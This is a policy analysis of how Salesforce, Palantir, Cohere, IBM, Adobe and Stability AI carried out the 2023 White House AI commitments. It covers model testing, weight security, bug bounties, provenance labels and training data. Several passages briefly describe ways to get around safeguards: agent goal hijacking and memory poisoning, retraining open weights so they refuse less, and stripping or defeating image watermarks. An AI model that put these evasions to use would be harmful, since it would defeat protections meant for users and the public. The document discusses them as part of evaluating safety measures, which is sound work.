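Palantir doesn't appear to have published a similar report. Wang and colleagues named eight companies that had released material about their conduct under the commitments. Seven of them had signed in July, and only Salesforce had signed in September. When FedScoop asked all 16 signatories in November 2024 whether they would keep the pledge, Salesforce replied with a general statement about guardrails, and the article included no reply from Palantir. Palantir's *AI ethics and governance* is organised around its own themes, such as fairness and accountability, and doesn't mention the White House.

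Salesforce deserves credit for publishing a claim that others could check, even though several of its entries barely addressed the promise. Without that claim, Wang and colleagues could not have disputed its bounty. Palantir's documentation may be more useful to an engineer setting up a test, but it contains no results for AIP that an outsider could question.

Wang and colleagues also warn that a company can weaken a pledge by simply declaring, in its own account, that it has done enough. They suggest a standard report six months after signing that lists the actions taken on each promise and explains what the company changed as a result. Salesforce's summary came a year after signing and rarely separates new work from old. Palantir could have explained, even in a short report, which promises it thought applied to AIP.

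### Safeguards for agents in 2025 and 2026

Both companies now sell systems that can take actions as well as answer questions. Salesforce's Agentforce lets customers set up agents for tasks such as handling a service request. Besides misleading someone with a wrong answer, as a chatbot may, an agent may wrongly change a customer's records before anyone notices.

Salesforce said in 2025 that its security staff tested Agentforce for ways to change an agent's goals, put false information into its memory, or exploit several agents working together. It also pauses automated processes so that a person can review important actions, a practice it calls "mindful friction". High-risk decisions need human oversight by default. Customers must tell people when they are dealing with an agent, and may not use the tools for automated decisions with legal effects.

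Salesforce may find it difficult to enforce those rules. Each customer controls the full record of its requests and the replies, which is good for privacy but makes it harder for Salesforce to notice misuse. According to Salesforce's report, staff check an incident against the rules after someone reports it. A customer that breaks the rules has little reason to report itself, and the people affected may not know that Salesforce supplied the agent.

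Palantir's 2026 documentation addresses similar issues from the customer's side. It describes features that let customers see the steps a language model took and the tools it used, control which version of an AI function is running, and return quickly to an earlier model. Palantir also advises customers not to use AI on "problems that should not be solved", and to consider the law and community norms before they begin, but it leaves that decision to them.

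## Cohere and IBM: language models for business customers

Cohere and IBM trained their own language models, so the promises on testing, model weights and public reports applied to them more directly than to Palantir or Salesforce. Of the eight September firms, they most resembled the developers the White House had in mind in July. But their models were less capable than the leading ones, and their customers were organisations, which often wanted to run a model where its developer couldn't see how they used it.

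### Command, Granite and watsonx

Cohere is a Canadian company founded in 2019, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025). Gomez, its chief executive, had co-written the Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind GPT-4, Claude and Cohere's own models. Cohere's Command models generate text. Customers use them, for example, to summarise contracts or answer employees' questions about company policy.

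In 2023 Cohere also released Coral, an assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation. The software finds relevant passages in the customer's documents, and the model then writes an answer that cites them. Cohere told the Senate that this reduced the problem of made-up answers, since users could check the citations.

IBM's *Building AI for business* (2023) introduced the company's Granite models on 7 September, five days before the White House event, and IBM (2023) announced their availability on 28 September. Futurum Group's *IBM Rolls New Granite AI Models, Continues watsonx Platform Momentum* describes them as models for business tasks such as summarising documents and extracting information. Customers could use them through watsonx, IBM's platform for building and managing AI applications.

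Granite was far from the frontier. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, a set of answers that IBM gave to Stanford researchers in 2025, puts the cost of Granite 3.0 8B at about $10 million and its final training run at 5.66 × 10²³ calculations. President Biden's October 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶, over 170 times as many. IBM chose to build small models, and its *Granite 4 bets big on small models* contrasts this approach with rivals' pursuit of models with a trillion parameters.

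### When the customer runs the model

A company that sends requests to a model on the developer's computers has to trust the developer with its data. Cohere therefore also lets customers run its models on their own hardware or in their own private cloud. Cohere (2025) explains in its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* that it has no access to the customer's data or computers in these cases. This is the kind of privacy Gomez said businesses needed, but it makes some other safety work harder.

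**Monitoring.** When Cohere can see how people use a model, it looks for attempts to produce harmful content and cuts off abusive accounts. In a private deployment, it relies on the customer to do this. A customer such as a bank has good reasons to monitor how its employees use AI, but one that intends to misuse the model does not. IBM gave up some oversight even on its own platform, where, under its terms, it "does not monitor or log foundation model input".

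Private deployment puts a copy of a Cohere model's weights on the customer's machines. Cohere can restrict which of its own employees have access to the weights, as the third promise requires, but it doesn't choose the customer's administrators. Before significant releases, it pays outsiders to try to break into the containers, the software packages in which it delivers its models.

IBM has less to protect because, like Nvidia, it publishes its models' weights. It controls access to them during training and storage, but sends them to launch partners about a week before release.

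Outside researchers can look for flaws to report by attacking a public service or a model they have downloaded, but they can't attack a bank's private installation. They may find a flaw in the model, but they would miss a mistake in how the bank connected it to customer records. Repairs can also take longer on a private installation because the customer has to install an updated container, whereas Cohere can change its own service directly.

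### Cohere's reasons and its Canadian commitments

When it signed, Cohere described the commitments as a foundation for regulation that would let people benefit from AI responsibly. Its president, Martin Kon, stressed the need to safeguard society's interests, including data protection.

Gomez gave Axios a more practical reason to welcome government involvement. He wanted guidelines on the safeguards required for particular uses, such as medicine or law, because they would make Cohere and its customers more comfortable "actually pressing the button on deployment". Clear rules could help Cohere's sales, since a hospital that doesn't know what the law requires may put off buying. The pledge did not include guidelines for particular uses.

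Cohere also worried about rules that would favour larger companies. In its Senate submission, it asked for obligations proportionate to a company's scale and sophistication, and called existential fear of AI a "convenient distraction for incumbents". The September commitments did not adjust for company size, but they were voluntary and Cohere could interpret much of the text for itself.

Cohere (2023) announced on 27 September that it had signed a similar voluntary code in Canada. According to Wang and colleagues, that code covers accountability, safety, fairness, human oversight and robustness, and applies both to companies that develop generative AI and to those that manage it in use. In October Cohere told the Senate that it was the only developer of large language models to have signed both the Canadian code and the White House commitments. The two documents overlap a good deal, so signing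 the second probably took little extra work.

Cohere was also talking to the Canadian government about binding rules in the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but the bill lapsed in January 2025. That August the government announced a partnership with Cohere, giving itself an interest in the success of a company it had asked to behave responsibly. Gomez linked the partnership to "sovereign AI solutions" for public services.

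### IBM's case for regulating uses

IBM doesn't appear to have published its reasons for signing. The closest available source is its chief executive's statement on the October 2023 executive order, *IBM CEO Welcomes US Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Krishna wrote of a "shared commitment to harness [AI] responsibly" and said the government's purchasing power could set the standard for trustworthy AI. IBM sells to governments, so it had an interest in helping to shape that standard. Krishna also argued that "open innovation" was the best way to address safety concerns, which fits IBM's decision to publish Granite's weights.

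IBM's main position on regulation, which Montgomery had given the Senate in May 2023, was that the law should regulate uses of AI according to their risk, not the technology itself. For example, one customer can use Granite to summarise restaurant reviews, and another can use the same model to summarise job applications. A rule based on the model's power would treat these customers alike, and would probably cover neither because Granite is small. If the rule were based on use, it would leave the first customer alone and require the employer to check for discrimination. The employer is also the one that knows how much the summaries affect its decisions.

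Regulating uses works well for mistakes by law-abiding customers, but much less well against deliberate misuse. A criminal won't register malware as a high-risk use, and IBM can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded. The developer is also the only company that can test a model before everyone else gets it. Developers should therefore still have some duties, even if those duties should be lighter for weaker models.

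IBM also had a commercial interest in this approach. It sells software that helps companies manage AI risks, and rules for companies that use AI would probably increase demand for that software.

### The evidence behind the scores

Up to the end of 2024, both firms had published more about their models than about how they tested them. Wang and colleagues gave IBM six of the seven points for public reporting and none of the three for testing. Cohere got five and one. Both companies described their models' capabilities and their suitable and unsuitable uses. The other judgements rested on this evidence:

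| Indicator | Cohere | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | No: no evidence found | No: staff volunteers tested models, but it was unclear for which risks |
| Outside testing | Yes: joined a public red-teaming challenge | No: an outside company tested Granite, but IBM gave few details |
| Coverage of risks | No: no evidence found | No: many evaluations, but not of every listed risk |
| Reporting limitations | Yes: listed the languages its model supports | Yes: described limitations in the model card |
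| Reporting harms to society | Yes: published toxicity and bias results | Yes: discussed them in the technical report |
| Reporting safety evaluations | No: nothing on severe risks | No: no results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Reporting adversarial tests | No: its bias tests didn't count | Yes: published red-teaming results |

The scoring on outside testing seems harsh on IBM. Cohere got its point for taking part in the challenge at DEF CON in August 2023, a month before it signed the pledge. IBM got nothing for having an outside company test Granite, which is closer to what the first promise describes. The scorers fairly criticized the missing details, but Cohere's participation in a public event also revealed little about its regular testing.

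IBM also got a point for publishing red-teaming results but none for red-teaming itself. The testing indicators required evidence about which risks IBM tested for and how it organised the tests. A reader who saw only the zero might wrongly conclude that IBM hadn't tested its models.

Neither company had published an account of how it was keeping the White House commitments. IBM (2024) said that "delivering on our commitments is of paramount importance", but that was in an announcement about the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a separate pledge backed by the Vatican.

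### Cohere's 2025 framework

In February 2025 Cohere published the framework that describes its private deployments. Cohere (2025) presented it as part of several industry commitments, one of which both Cohere and IBM had signed at the Seoul AI summit the year before. METR's list of twelve frontier safety policies includes Cohere's framework but has no entry for IBM.

Cohere starts with what could go wrong, through either deliberate misuse or ordinary errors, and with threats to its systems, such as stolen models or corrupted training data. It then rates the likelihood and severity of each harm in the setting where a business would use the model. It gives four examples:

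| Harm | Business setting | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Summarising job applicants' CVs | High | High |
| Insecure code | Helping a company's programmers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Misusing a writing assistant | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Asking a model for code to use in a crime | Low | High to very high |

This is a sensible way to find the problems most customers will have. A biased CV summary can lose someone a job even if nobody intends harm, and tests for weapons knowledge would never reveal that bias. Cohere also accepts that the ratings would be different for a public chatbot.

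Cohere rates malware as an unlikely misuse of its models because employers usually control how their staff use company software, not because the models can't write it. The rating doesn't hold where those controls are missing.

The rule for launching a model is weaker. Cohere's chief scientist makes the final decision, and the company considers a model safe enough if its tests show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions. Because the rule sets no minimum standard, a flaw in the last model can remain in the next one. The rule could also miss new dangers. If a new model refused requests for malware as often as the old one but wrote much better malware when someone got past its safeguards, it would be more dangerous even though its refusal rate hadn't regressed.

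The framework does fill some gaps in Cohere's earlier disclosures. Cohere now says it restricts access to unreleased weights even more tightly than access to its other systems. Wang and colleagues had not awarded Cohere that point because it had described only its limits on access to cloud infrastructure. Cohere also says it pays outsiders for security findings and conducts red-teaming during development and after launch.

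### IBM's newer safety documents

IBM has given Stanford a more precise release rule. It tests Granite with AttaQ, a public set of questions designed to provoke harmful answers, and holds back any model with an average score below 0.8. A higher score is safer. The test covers seven risks:

- explicit content
- deception
- discrimination
- harmful information
- violence
- substance abuse
- leaks of personal information

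Granite 3.0 8B scored between 0.81 and 0.87 on each, with an average of about 0.85.

Outsiders can run the same questions, and the minimum doesn't depend on how the previous model performed. Both are improvements on Cohere's rule. But an average can hide a serious weakness, since a model that scored 0.9 on six risks and 0.2 on the seventh would still reach 0.8. The list also has no category for weapons or hacking, although "harmful information" could include some of both.

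IBM also named two companies it pays for outside testing, Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer. IBM says it has no control over their results, but the companies report to IBM rather than to the public. This information partly addresses the scorers' complaint about missing details.

These disclosures helped IBM get the top score, 95%, in Stanford's 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *IBM Granite 4.0 Achieves 2x Faster AI Inference Speeds*. The index measures openness rather than safety, so a company can, for example, earn the point on risk thresholds by disclosing that it has none.

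IBM addressed the fourth promise, on which it had scored zero, with Granite 4.0 later in 2025. *IBM Granite 4.0*, by Soule and Bergmann, announced a bug bounty of up to $100,000 for flaws in Granite, including ways around its safeguards. The bounty met the terms of the promise two years after IBM signed.

Soule and Bergmann also promoted Granite's certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and said organisations could use the models confidently "even in high-stakes contexts". Certification is good evidence that IBM follows a documented process, but it doesn't justify that claim, because a hospital would still need to test how often Granite makes mistakes with the hospital's records.

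IBM now signs its model files cryptographically, so users can check that nobody has altered them. *Securing AI Supply Chains*, by Maloney and Parikh, reports that Cohere does the same for its models on the download site Hugging Face. Signing protects users from tampered copies but doesn't prevent anyone from misusing a genuine one.

IBM's most useful safety product for customers who run models privately may be Granite Guardian, a family of models that check requests and replies. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* lists harmful content, attempts to evade safeguards and made-up answers among the problems they detect. Customers can use them to do the monitoring that IBM can't, but they are optional for anyone who downloads the model, as Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails are.

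IBM's Granite models have remained small. The later Granite 4.2 models have 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters, according to IntuitionLabs' *IBM Granite 4.2 model guide*. IBM's model card, *Granite 4.2 8B*, describes a final training phase that uses people's preferences to improve safety as well as helpfulness and conversation.

### Do models behind the frontier need extreme-risk tests?

Some developers set thresholds for catastrophic abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and treat a model that crosses one as too dangerous to release. Cohere decided not to base its launch decisions on such thresholds, arguing that the research behind them is immature. Studies of biological risk, for instance, concentrate on access to information and neglect the other steps an attacker would have to take. They also don't systematically compare language models with other sources, such as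 the internet. Cohere prefers to focus on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

Gomez had made a similar argument in 2023, when he told Axios that regulation should focus on the most likely risks, such as misinformation, large-scale phishing and loss of privacy, which he called "very amplified existing risk". IBM doesn't seem to have argued publicly that extreme-risk tests are unsuitable for Granite, but the seven risks it tests for suggest similar priorities.

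There is a good case for this when a model is very weak. Someone looking for help with a weapon could download a stronger open-weight model, so withholding a Granite model with 3 billion parameters would make little difference. Expert trials are also expensive, and IBM might do more good by spending the money on finding discrimination in hiring.

But Cohere's criticism of the research is a reason to interpret test results cautiously, not to skip the tests, because nobody can be confident that the danger is small if there is not yet a good way to measure it.

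A model weaker than the best available can also be useful to criminals. Businesses want models that write good code, and the same skill helps with malware. IBM included cybersecurity data in Granite 4.0's later training. Such data is useful for defending a network but may also help someone attack one. For a phishing campaign, a cheap model that someone can run privately may be more convenient than a stronger one whose developer watches for abuse.

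Publishing a model's weights weakens Cohere's argument further. On its website, Cohere describes Command A+ as its most powerful language model and "available open-source". People who download it don't have an employer checking how they use it, so Cohere's main reason for rating malware as unlikely doesn't apply to them. They can also retrain the model to refuse fewer requests. Gomez said that much of what bad actors could do with open models was "very real".

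Cohere has also played down how far its models are from the frontier. In its 2025 submission on the White House's AI action plan, it argued that the most advanced language models were "trending about the same" in performance. If Cohere's own models are part of that trend, they may also be catching up in dangerous skills, which would make it harder to justify testing them less.

Cohere's customers have changed too. In June 2025 it promoted its models to defence and intelligence services (Cohere, 2025), and in May 2026 it announced FedRAMP High authorisation, a high-level security approval for sales to US federal agencies. These customers may have strict controls, but some will use the models for much more sensitive work than answering questions about company policy.

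Neither firm needs to run every test that a frontier developer would. They could start by giving each major release a short automated test of knowledge about biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking, such as the WMDP test that Scale helped to create. They could then reserve expert trials for models that score close to stronger models whose dangers other developers have already studied. This would cost little compared with the $10 million that IBM spent on Granite 3.0 8B, and publishing the results would give customers evidence on the severe risks that both companies left out of their reports.

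## Adobe and Stability AI: closed and open image generators

Of the eight firms that joined in September, only Adobe and Stability AI had flagship models that generated images, so the fifth promise, on labelling AI content, applied to them most directly. Adobe keeps its model, Firefly, on its own servers. Stability AI publishes the weights of Stable Diffusion for anyone to download, which makes it much harder to guarantee that every image is labelled.

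### Firefly and Stable Diffusion

Both generators work in broadly the same way. The developer adds random noise to captioned pictures and trains the model to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the user's description.

When someone uses Firefly, Adobe's servers make the picture and send it back. Adobe can therefore refuse a request, check the result, label it before the user receives it, or close the user's account.

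Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with research partners in 2022. People can run it on a home computer without telling the company, and retrain it on their own pictures. Brooks, then the company's head of public policy, said in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that people had downloaded its models over 100 million times by November 2023. He also cited an estimate that up to 80% of all AI-generated images were made with Stable Diffusion models. Stability AI also runs a hosted service, where it has the same kinds of control as Adobe.

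The two firms also disagreed about training data. A week after Adobe signed, its general counsel explained in *Why AI?* (Rao, 2023) that it had trained Firefly on licensed pictures from its Adobe Stock library, openly licensed work, out-of-copyright pictures and "moderated generative AI content". He argued that this minimised the risk of Firefly imitating a particular artist's style. The AI-generated content weakens his argument, because Adobe didn't choose what other companies' generators had learned from. Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that about 5% of Firefly's training pictures were AI-generated, some of them by Midjourney, a rival.

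Stability AI trained its image generator on billions of pictures and captions from the web. Brooks defended this as fair use under US copyright law, and the company let artists ask to have their work left out of future versions. Unlike licensing, which at least starts with an agreement, this option helped only artists who knew about the training.

### How Content Credentials work

Adobe labels Firefly's pictures with Content Credentials, a form of provenance data. They follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe founded with Microsoft, the BBC and others in 2021. When someone makes a picture with Firefly, Adobe's software takes four steps:

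1. It writes a record of how the file was made, including the tool's name and the fact that AI generated the picture.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one pixel.
3. It signs the record and the hash with Adobe's secret key, and adds a certificate that identifies the signer.
4. It stores the whole package in the image file.

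If the user then edits the picture in software that supports the standard, the software can add a second signed record that refers to the first, so the file builds up a history.

Anyone who receives the file can open it in a checker, such as the Verify website that Adobe developed. The checker recalculates the hash and compares it with the signed one. It also confirms that the signature matches the certificate and that the certificate comes from a trusted issuer. If all these checks pass, it displays the history.

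| What happened to the file | What the checker finds |
|---|---|
| Nobody changed it | A valid signature and the file's history |
| Someone edited it in software that supports credentials | A new record, linked to the earlier one |
| Someone edited it in other software, which kept the old record | A warning that the picture and the record don't match |
| Someone removed the record | Nothing, unless a watermark or fingerprint leads to a stored copy |

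The main weakness of Firefly's credentials is that they can be lost. A screenshot copies the picture without its credential, and many websites delete such data when they process an upload. A picture with no credential could be an ordinary photograph, a picture from a generator that doesn't add credentials, or a Firefly picture that has lost its credential.

Adobe combines the signed record with an invisible watermark and a fingerprint. The watermark carries an identifier that leads to a copy of the record in an online database. The fingerprint is a compact description of what the picture looks like, so a checker can search for a match even if the watermark is damaged. These methods can recover a picture's history after a screenshot, but only if someone has stored the record and the checker knows where to look.

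A valid credential shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the scene was genuine, because a photographer can sign a picture of a staged event. In September 2025 a photographer found a way to make a Nikon camera sign a picture it hadn't taken. Nikon suspended its credential service and revoked the certificates.

Adobe marks more AI-generated content than the White House commitments require. Under the commitments, companies have to mark only content from systems they introduce after developing a watermarking system, and they can leave out images that are "readily distinguishable from reality", such as a cartoon dragon. Adobe's software can label the dragon as easily as a fake news photograph.

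### What signing added for Adobe

Adobe had been working on labels since 2019, when it co-founded the Content Authenticity Initiative, a coalition that promotes Content Credentials. In written answers after a Senate hearing in July 2023, Rao (2023) agreed that companies should explicitly disclose the use of AI and pointed to the coalition's work. Firefly had been attaching credentials since its launch that spring, months before Adobe signed. Adobe deserves its four points out of four for marking, but they aren't evidence that the pledge changed anything.

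The pledge could have helped Adobe indirectly by encouraging other companies to use the same labeling system. A label is of little use if only one company adds it and no website displays it. Rao (2024) reports in *Adobe on Fighting To Restore Trust Online* that the coalition had over 3,000 members by April 2024, roughly double the figure Wang and colleagues cite from Adobe's signing-day post. But other companies had their own reasons to join, including that year's elections, in which some four billion people were expected to vote.

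Adobe gave general reasons for signing. Rao called the commitments "a strong foundation" for responsible AI and a step in the continuing work between industry and government. In a case study for Partnership on AI's *Synthetic Media Framework* (2024), Adobe listed the commitments and its own ethics principles among several efforts to deal with the harms of generated content. It said labels could build trust by showing which AI tools someone had used.

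On signing day, Adobe also promoted the FAIR Act, its proposal for a federal law that would let artists sue people who use AI to impersonate them or their style for commercial gain, with damages set by statute (Fortune (2023)). The pledge did not include this measure. Rao had also proposed a "Do Not Train" tag that artists could attach to their work.

An artist whose style someone has copied might well find such a law more useful than a watermark. The law would also suit Adobe, because the artist would sue the person who typed the request and would have to show that the imitation was intentional, so the company that supplied the generator would face little new risk. Adobe could also ask for the tag without giving up much, since it had built its product mainly on licensed work and many of its competitors hadn't.

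The pledge may have had more effect on Adobe's bug bounty. The bounty earned the only point that Wang and colleagues gave any of the September firms for flaw reports. In 2024, after signing the pledge, Adobe extended the bounty to Firefly and to its implementation of Content Credentials. The timing doesn't prove that the pledge was the cause, and Adobe already had a large security programme.

Covering Content Credentials was sensible. A flaw that let someone attach a genuine Adobe signature to another person's picture could do more harm than an unlabelled fake, because people would have a reason to believe the picture. Adgully's *Adobe partners with ethical hackers for building protected, more secure AI tools* quoted Rao making a similar point, that security researchers "now can help combat the spread of misinformation".

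Adobe published much less about what Firefly does when someone tries to misuse it. It said it conducted red-teaming, but Wang and colleagues couldn't tell which risks the tests covered. They found a list of Firefly's known limitations and many prohibited uses, but no results from safety or adversarial tests. Useful results for an image generator could include how often testers got it to produce a sexual picture of a real person or a convincing identity card. Because the model is closed, outsiders can test it only through Adobe's service and under Adobe's terms, which makes the company's own results more important.

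### Labels that users can switch off

Stability AI labels pictures made on its own service much as Adobe does. Brooks told senators that the company added invisible watermarks and provenance data to images made through its interfaces. It had also started before the pledge. In a May 2023 submission to a Senate subcommittee, Stability AI (2023) said it was already implementing the C2PA standard on its hosted services.

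Once someone downloads the model, they can avoid marking its images as AI-generated. The original Stable Diffusion code added an invisible watermark after the model finished the picture, and researchers at Meta pointed out in 2023 that anyone running the code could stop this by deleting one line. Provenance data is just as easy to avoid, because the user chooses the program that saves the file. A dishonest user also couldn't sign an image as Stability AI, because the company can't put its secret key in software that everyone can read.

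The Meta researchers proposed Stable Signature, which builds the watermark into the model's weights. The developer retrains the last part of the generator, which turns the model's internal description into pixels, so that every picture contains a hidden signature. Users can no longer remove the watermark by deleting a line of code. A determined user could still retrain that part or replace it with an older, unmarked version, but many people who share fakes wouldn't bother, so the method would be an improvement.

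It is unclear how much of this the pledge required. The duty covers content "created by any of their publicly available systems within scope". If that means only Stability AI's own service, the company could keep its promise while most Stable Diffusion pictures went unlabelled. If it includes copies on other people's computers, probably no developer of an open-weight image model could fully keep the promise. The White House had accepted in July that companies might publish weights, so it should have explained how the labelling promise would apply in that case. It could at least have asked developers to use the most durable watermark available in the weights they publish.

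Stability AI missed only one point for marking, the one for sound, where Wang and colleagues found no evidence of watermarks or provenance data. This seems inconsistent, because they gave Amazon the same point on the grounds that its flagship, Nova, didn't produce sound, and neither did Stable Diffusion 3.5, the flagship on which they scored Stability AI. The company offered a separate music generator, Stable Audio, so the zero reflects a real gap in its disclosures, but the scorers didn't look beyond the flagship for other firms.

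Stability AI was judged more generously on whether it provided a tool to identify its own content, and got credit because its service attached Content Credentials. A checker can read these, but it can't use them to recognise a picture that someone generated on their own computer or one that has lost its credentials.

### Guarding weights before publishing them

Like Nvidia, Stability AI promised to guard its weights only until it published them, which could be weeks after it first offered a model. The company offered Stable Diffusion 3 through its own service in April 2024 and released the first weights in June.

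A developer may also keep versions that it never intends to publish. If it adjusts a trained model to produce fewer sexual images, the earlier version is more dangerous, and a leak of that version would matter even after the safer one was public. Stability AI published nothing about its security that earned a point, so outsiders can't tell how well it protected any such versions.

Stability AI accepted the general principle. In a May 2023 submission, it suggested that authorities consider security guidelines for organisations developing highly capable models that met set criteria for serious risk. It evidently meant models stronger than its own. Emad Mostaque, then its chief executive, had signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for greater caution in developing powerful AI. The company described its own aim as practical tools, "not a quest for godlike intelligence".

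### Stability AI's case for openness

Brooks argued that researchers and officials can inspect an open model instead of trusting its developer. Small companies can build on it without spending tens of millions of dollars, and a hospital can run it without sending patients' data to anyone else. He also warned that without open models, a few large technology companies would control the systems that other businesses depend on.

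These are substantial benefits. Brooks also claimed that openness improves safety, because developers can retrain a model to reduce bias or other bad behaviour without much computing power. That is true, but a small developer can just as easily retrain a model to behave worse, for example by teaching it to make sexual images.

He admitted that people could use image models for misleading or unlawful deepfakes, and described four layers of protection:

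- The developer filters the training data and adjusts the model before release.
- Whoever runs the model as a service blocks unsafe requests and pictures.
- Laws against fraud, abuse and similar conduct apply to the user.
- Other companies use AI to detect harmful content.

Only the first layer comes with the download, and retraining can undo it. The last two usually apply after someone has made the picture.

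Brooks wanted policymakers to weigh how much an open model adds to the risk of catastrophe against its benefits. That test is less reassuring for sexual images of real people than for weapons. A cheap, private generator can harm a great many people one at a time with such images, even though they don't require a frontier model or cause a catastrophe in the usual sense.

Stability AI said little about why it signed. Brooks listed the White House commitments as evidence that the company was committed to safe development, alongside a British government statement on child sexual abuse and the public test of AI models at DEF CON. Signing may also have helped the company lobby against strict licensing rules by showing that an open developer could make the same promises as closed ones. The pledge doesn't seem to have stayed prominent, since Stability AI's *Collaboration is Key to Safe Innovation*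 lists five activities with governments, including an AI testing programme in Singapore, but not the White House commitments.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, three months after Stability AI signed the commitments, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory examined LAION-5B, the dataset used for much of Stable Diffusion's training. LAION, a German nonprofit, had gathered links to about 5.85 billion images on the web, with their captions. It didn't host the images, so developers downloaded them from the links.

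Thiel's report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), describes how he found suspected child sexual abuse material without viewing it. He used software to pick out entries likely to be sexual and compared them with databases of fingerprints of known abuse images. He then searched for entries that closely resembled the matches. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and child protection organisations confirmed many of them.

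That is about one entry in 1.8 million, and Thiel thought the true number was higher. Even a tiny share is serious, because each picture records the abuse of a child and anyone who downloaded the full collection probably possessed illegal images. The effect on the models is harder to measure. A generator that has learned from pictures of children and from adult pornography can combine the two even if its training data contained no abuse images, so removing the 3,226 entries would have been necessary but not enough to prevent models from generating such images.

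LAION took the collection offline and published a cleaned version in August 2024. Stability AI said it had trained its models on a filtered part of LAION-5B and then adjusted them to reduce any remaining problems. It also said it hadn't released Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older version that Thiel's report identified as especially popular for explicit images. Another company, Runway, had released that version.

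The response was fair but incomplete. In its May 2023 submission, Stability AI had claimed to filter unsafe images only for versions "developed exclusively by Stability AI". The early versions it had made with partners were already on many people's computers, and neither company could recall them.

The same submission had defended open collections such as LAION-5B on the grounds that they "invite scrutiny". Thiel's work supports this, since he could examine LAION-5B only because LAION had published it. Nobody outside Adobe can check Firefly's training pictures in the same way. But Thiel's examination came more than a year after developers had started training on LAION-5B. Developers should screen open collections for known abuse images before training on them.

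The White House text sets no duty to screen training data, disclose it, license it or respect an artist's objection. The closest clause is a general promise of "protecting children", which could include screening but doesn't mention it. Adobe also signed the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which did cover responsible sourcing of datasets, according to Engadget's *White House gets voluntary commitments from AI companies to curb deepfake porn*.

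Wang and colleagues gave both firms the point for protecting children, but on different evidence. Adobe uses tools that compare files with known abuse images and block matches, though these tools can't recognise newly generated images. Stability AI had joined a child-safety programme run by two nonprofits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human. The programme was aimed at generated abuse images, and developers who joined promised to source training data responsibly, although these promises were also voluntary. Stability AI's commitment to share information about abuse material also earned it a point under the second promise.

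### Labels and models since 2025

More devices and programs now create Content Credentials. Google's Pixel 10 phones, which went on sale in 2025, attach them to every photograph taken with their built-in camera app. Photographers can use them as evidence that a picture is real, instead of relying on the absence of an AI label. The EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation includes commitments on provenance and the C2PA standard, as Adobe noted in its report under the code.

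Websites have been slower to show the information. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in a description that they had to open. Even if Adobe signs every Firefly picture correctly, most people may never see the label. The White House pledge couldn't fix this by itself, because it applied to the companies that made content and didn't require platforms to keep or display labels.

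Invisible watermarks survive uploads better, but a deliberate attack can defeat them. *UnMarker* (2025), by Kassis and Hengartner of the University of Waterloo, presents software that changes the patterns in a picture where watermarks have to be embedded. It doesn't require knowledge of which watermark the picture contains or access to the detector. The detection rate fell to 43% at most, even for the most resistant watermarks. Watermarks are still useful for identifying pictures from people who aren't trying to hide anything, but a platform or a court shouldn't treat a missing watermark as evidence that a picture is real.

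Adobe's product has become less closed. By October 2025, when Adobe introduced Firefly Image Model 5, the Firefly app also offered image generators from other companies, including Google and OpenAI. Adobe attaches credentials that show whether a picture came from a Firefly model or a partner's. This fits the fifth promise, which requires a label to identify the service or model. But Adobe's claims about licensed training data cover only its own models, so customers who choose a partner's model lose that assurance.

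By September 2026 Adobe was also adding AI agents to its products. An agent may use several tools to finish one picture, and the record of the picture's history stays complete only if every tool preserves it.

Stability AI joined an introductory programme of the Tech Coalition, an industry group that fights online child abuse, in 2025 and later became a full member. The company has also moved closer to Adobe on training data in at least one product. It said it trained Stable Audio 2.5, a music generator for businesses launched in September 2025, entirely on licensed recordings. Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in October 2024, can still be downloaded, and the people who run it still decide whether to label their pictures.

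## Why the firms joined and what their joining showed

The eight firms said little about why they signed, and most of it was general, so any account of their motives has to rest partly on what they did before and after. Delmas and Terlaak (2017), in *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements*, list three benefits that companies can gain from similar pledges on pollution: a lighter regulatory burden, new skills ahead of competitors, and a way to show customers that they behave responsibly. For the AI firms, the first would have meant a say in the executive order and the laws that the federal government was preparing.

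### A voice in the coming rules

If the firms signed to gain influence, they should have gained access they lacked before, or that companies outside the pledge didn't get. One test came on 13 September, the day after the signing, when Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held the first of nine planned AI Insight Forums, closed meetings where senators heard from technology executives, unions and civil rights groups. The participant list from Schumer's office, which Roll Call published, included the chief executives of three of the eight firms: Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Alex Karp of Palantir and Arvind Krishna of IBM. Senator Todd Young's office also named Huang in its account of the day, *Young, Colleagues Host First “AI Insight Forum” with Tech Leaders* (2023).

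None of the three seems to have needed to sign the pledge to get into the forum. Edgerton (2023), in *Bill Gates, CEOs of IBM and Palantir to Join Schumer’s AI Forum*, reported on 30 August that Karp and Krishna would attend. A week before the signing, Tech Brew (2023) named Huang as an expected guest and noted that Schumer had given details of the forums at IBM's Manhattan office in July. The guests also included Elon Musk and Clément Delangue, whose companies, xAI and Hugging Face (a site for sharing AI models), hadn't signed.

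The explanation is harder to dismiss for the smaller firms. Cohere, Stability AI and Scale AI submitted statements to later forums that year, and Cohere and Stability AI mentioned the commitments in theirs. But senators ran the forums, so signing a White House pledge could at most have recommended a firm to them.

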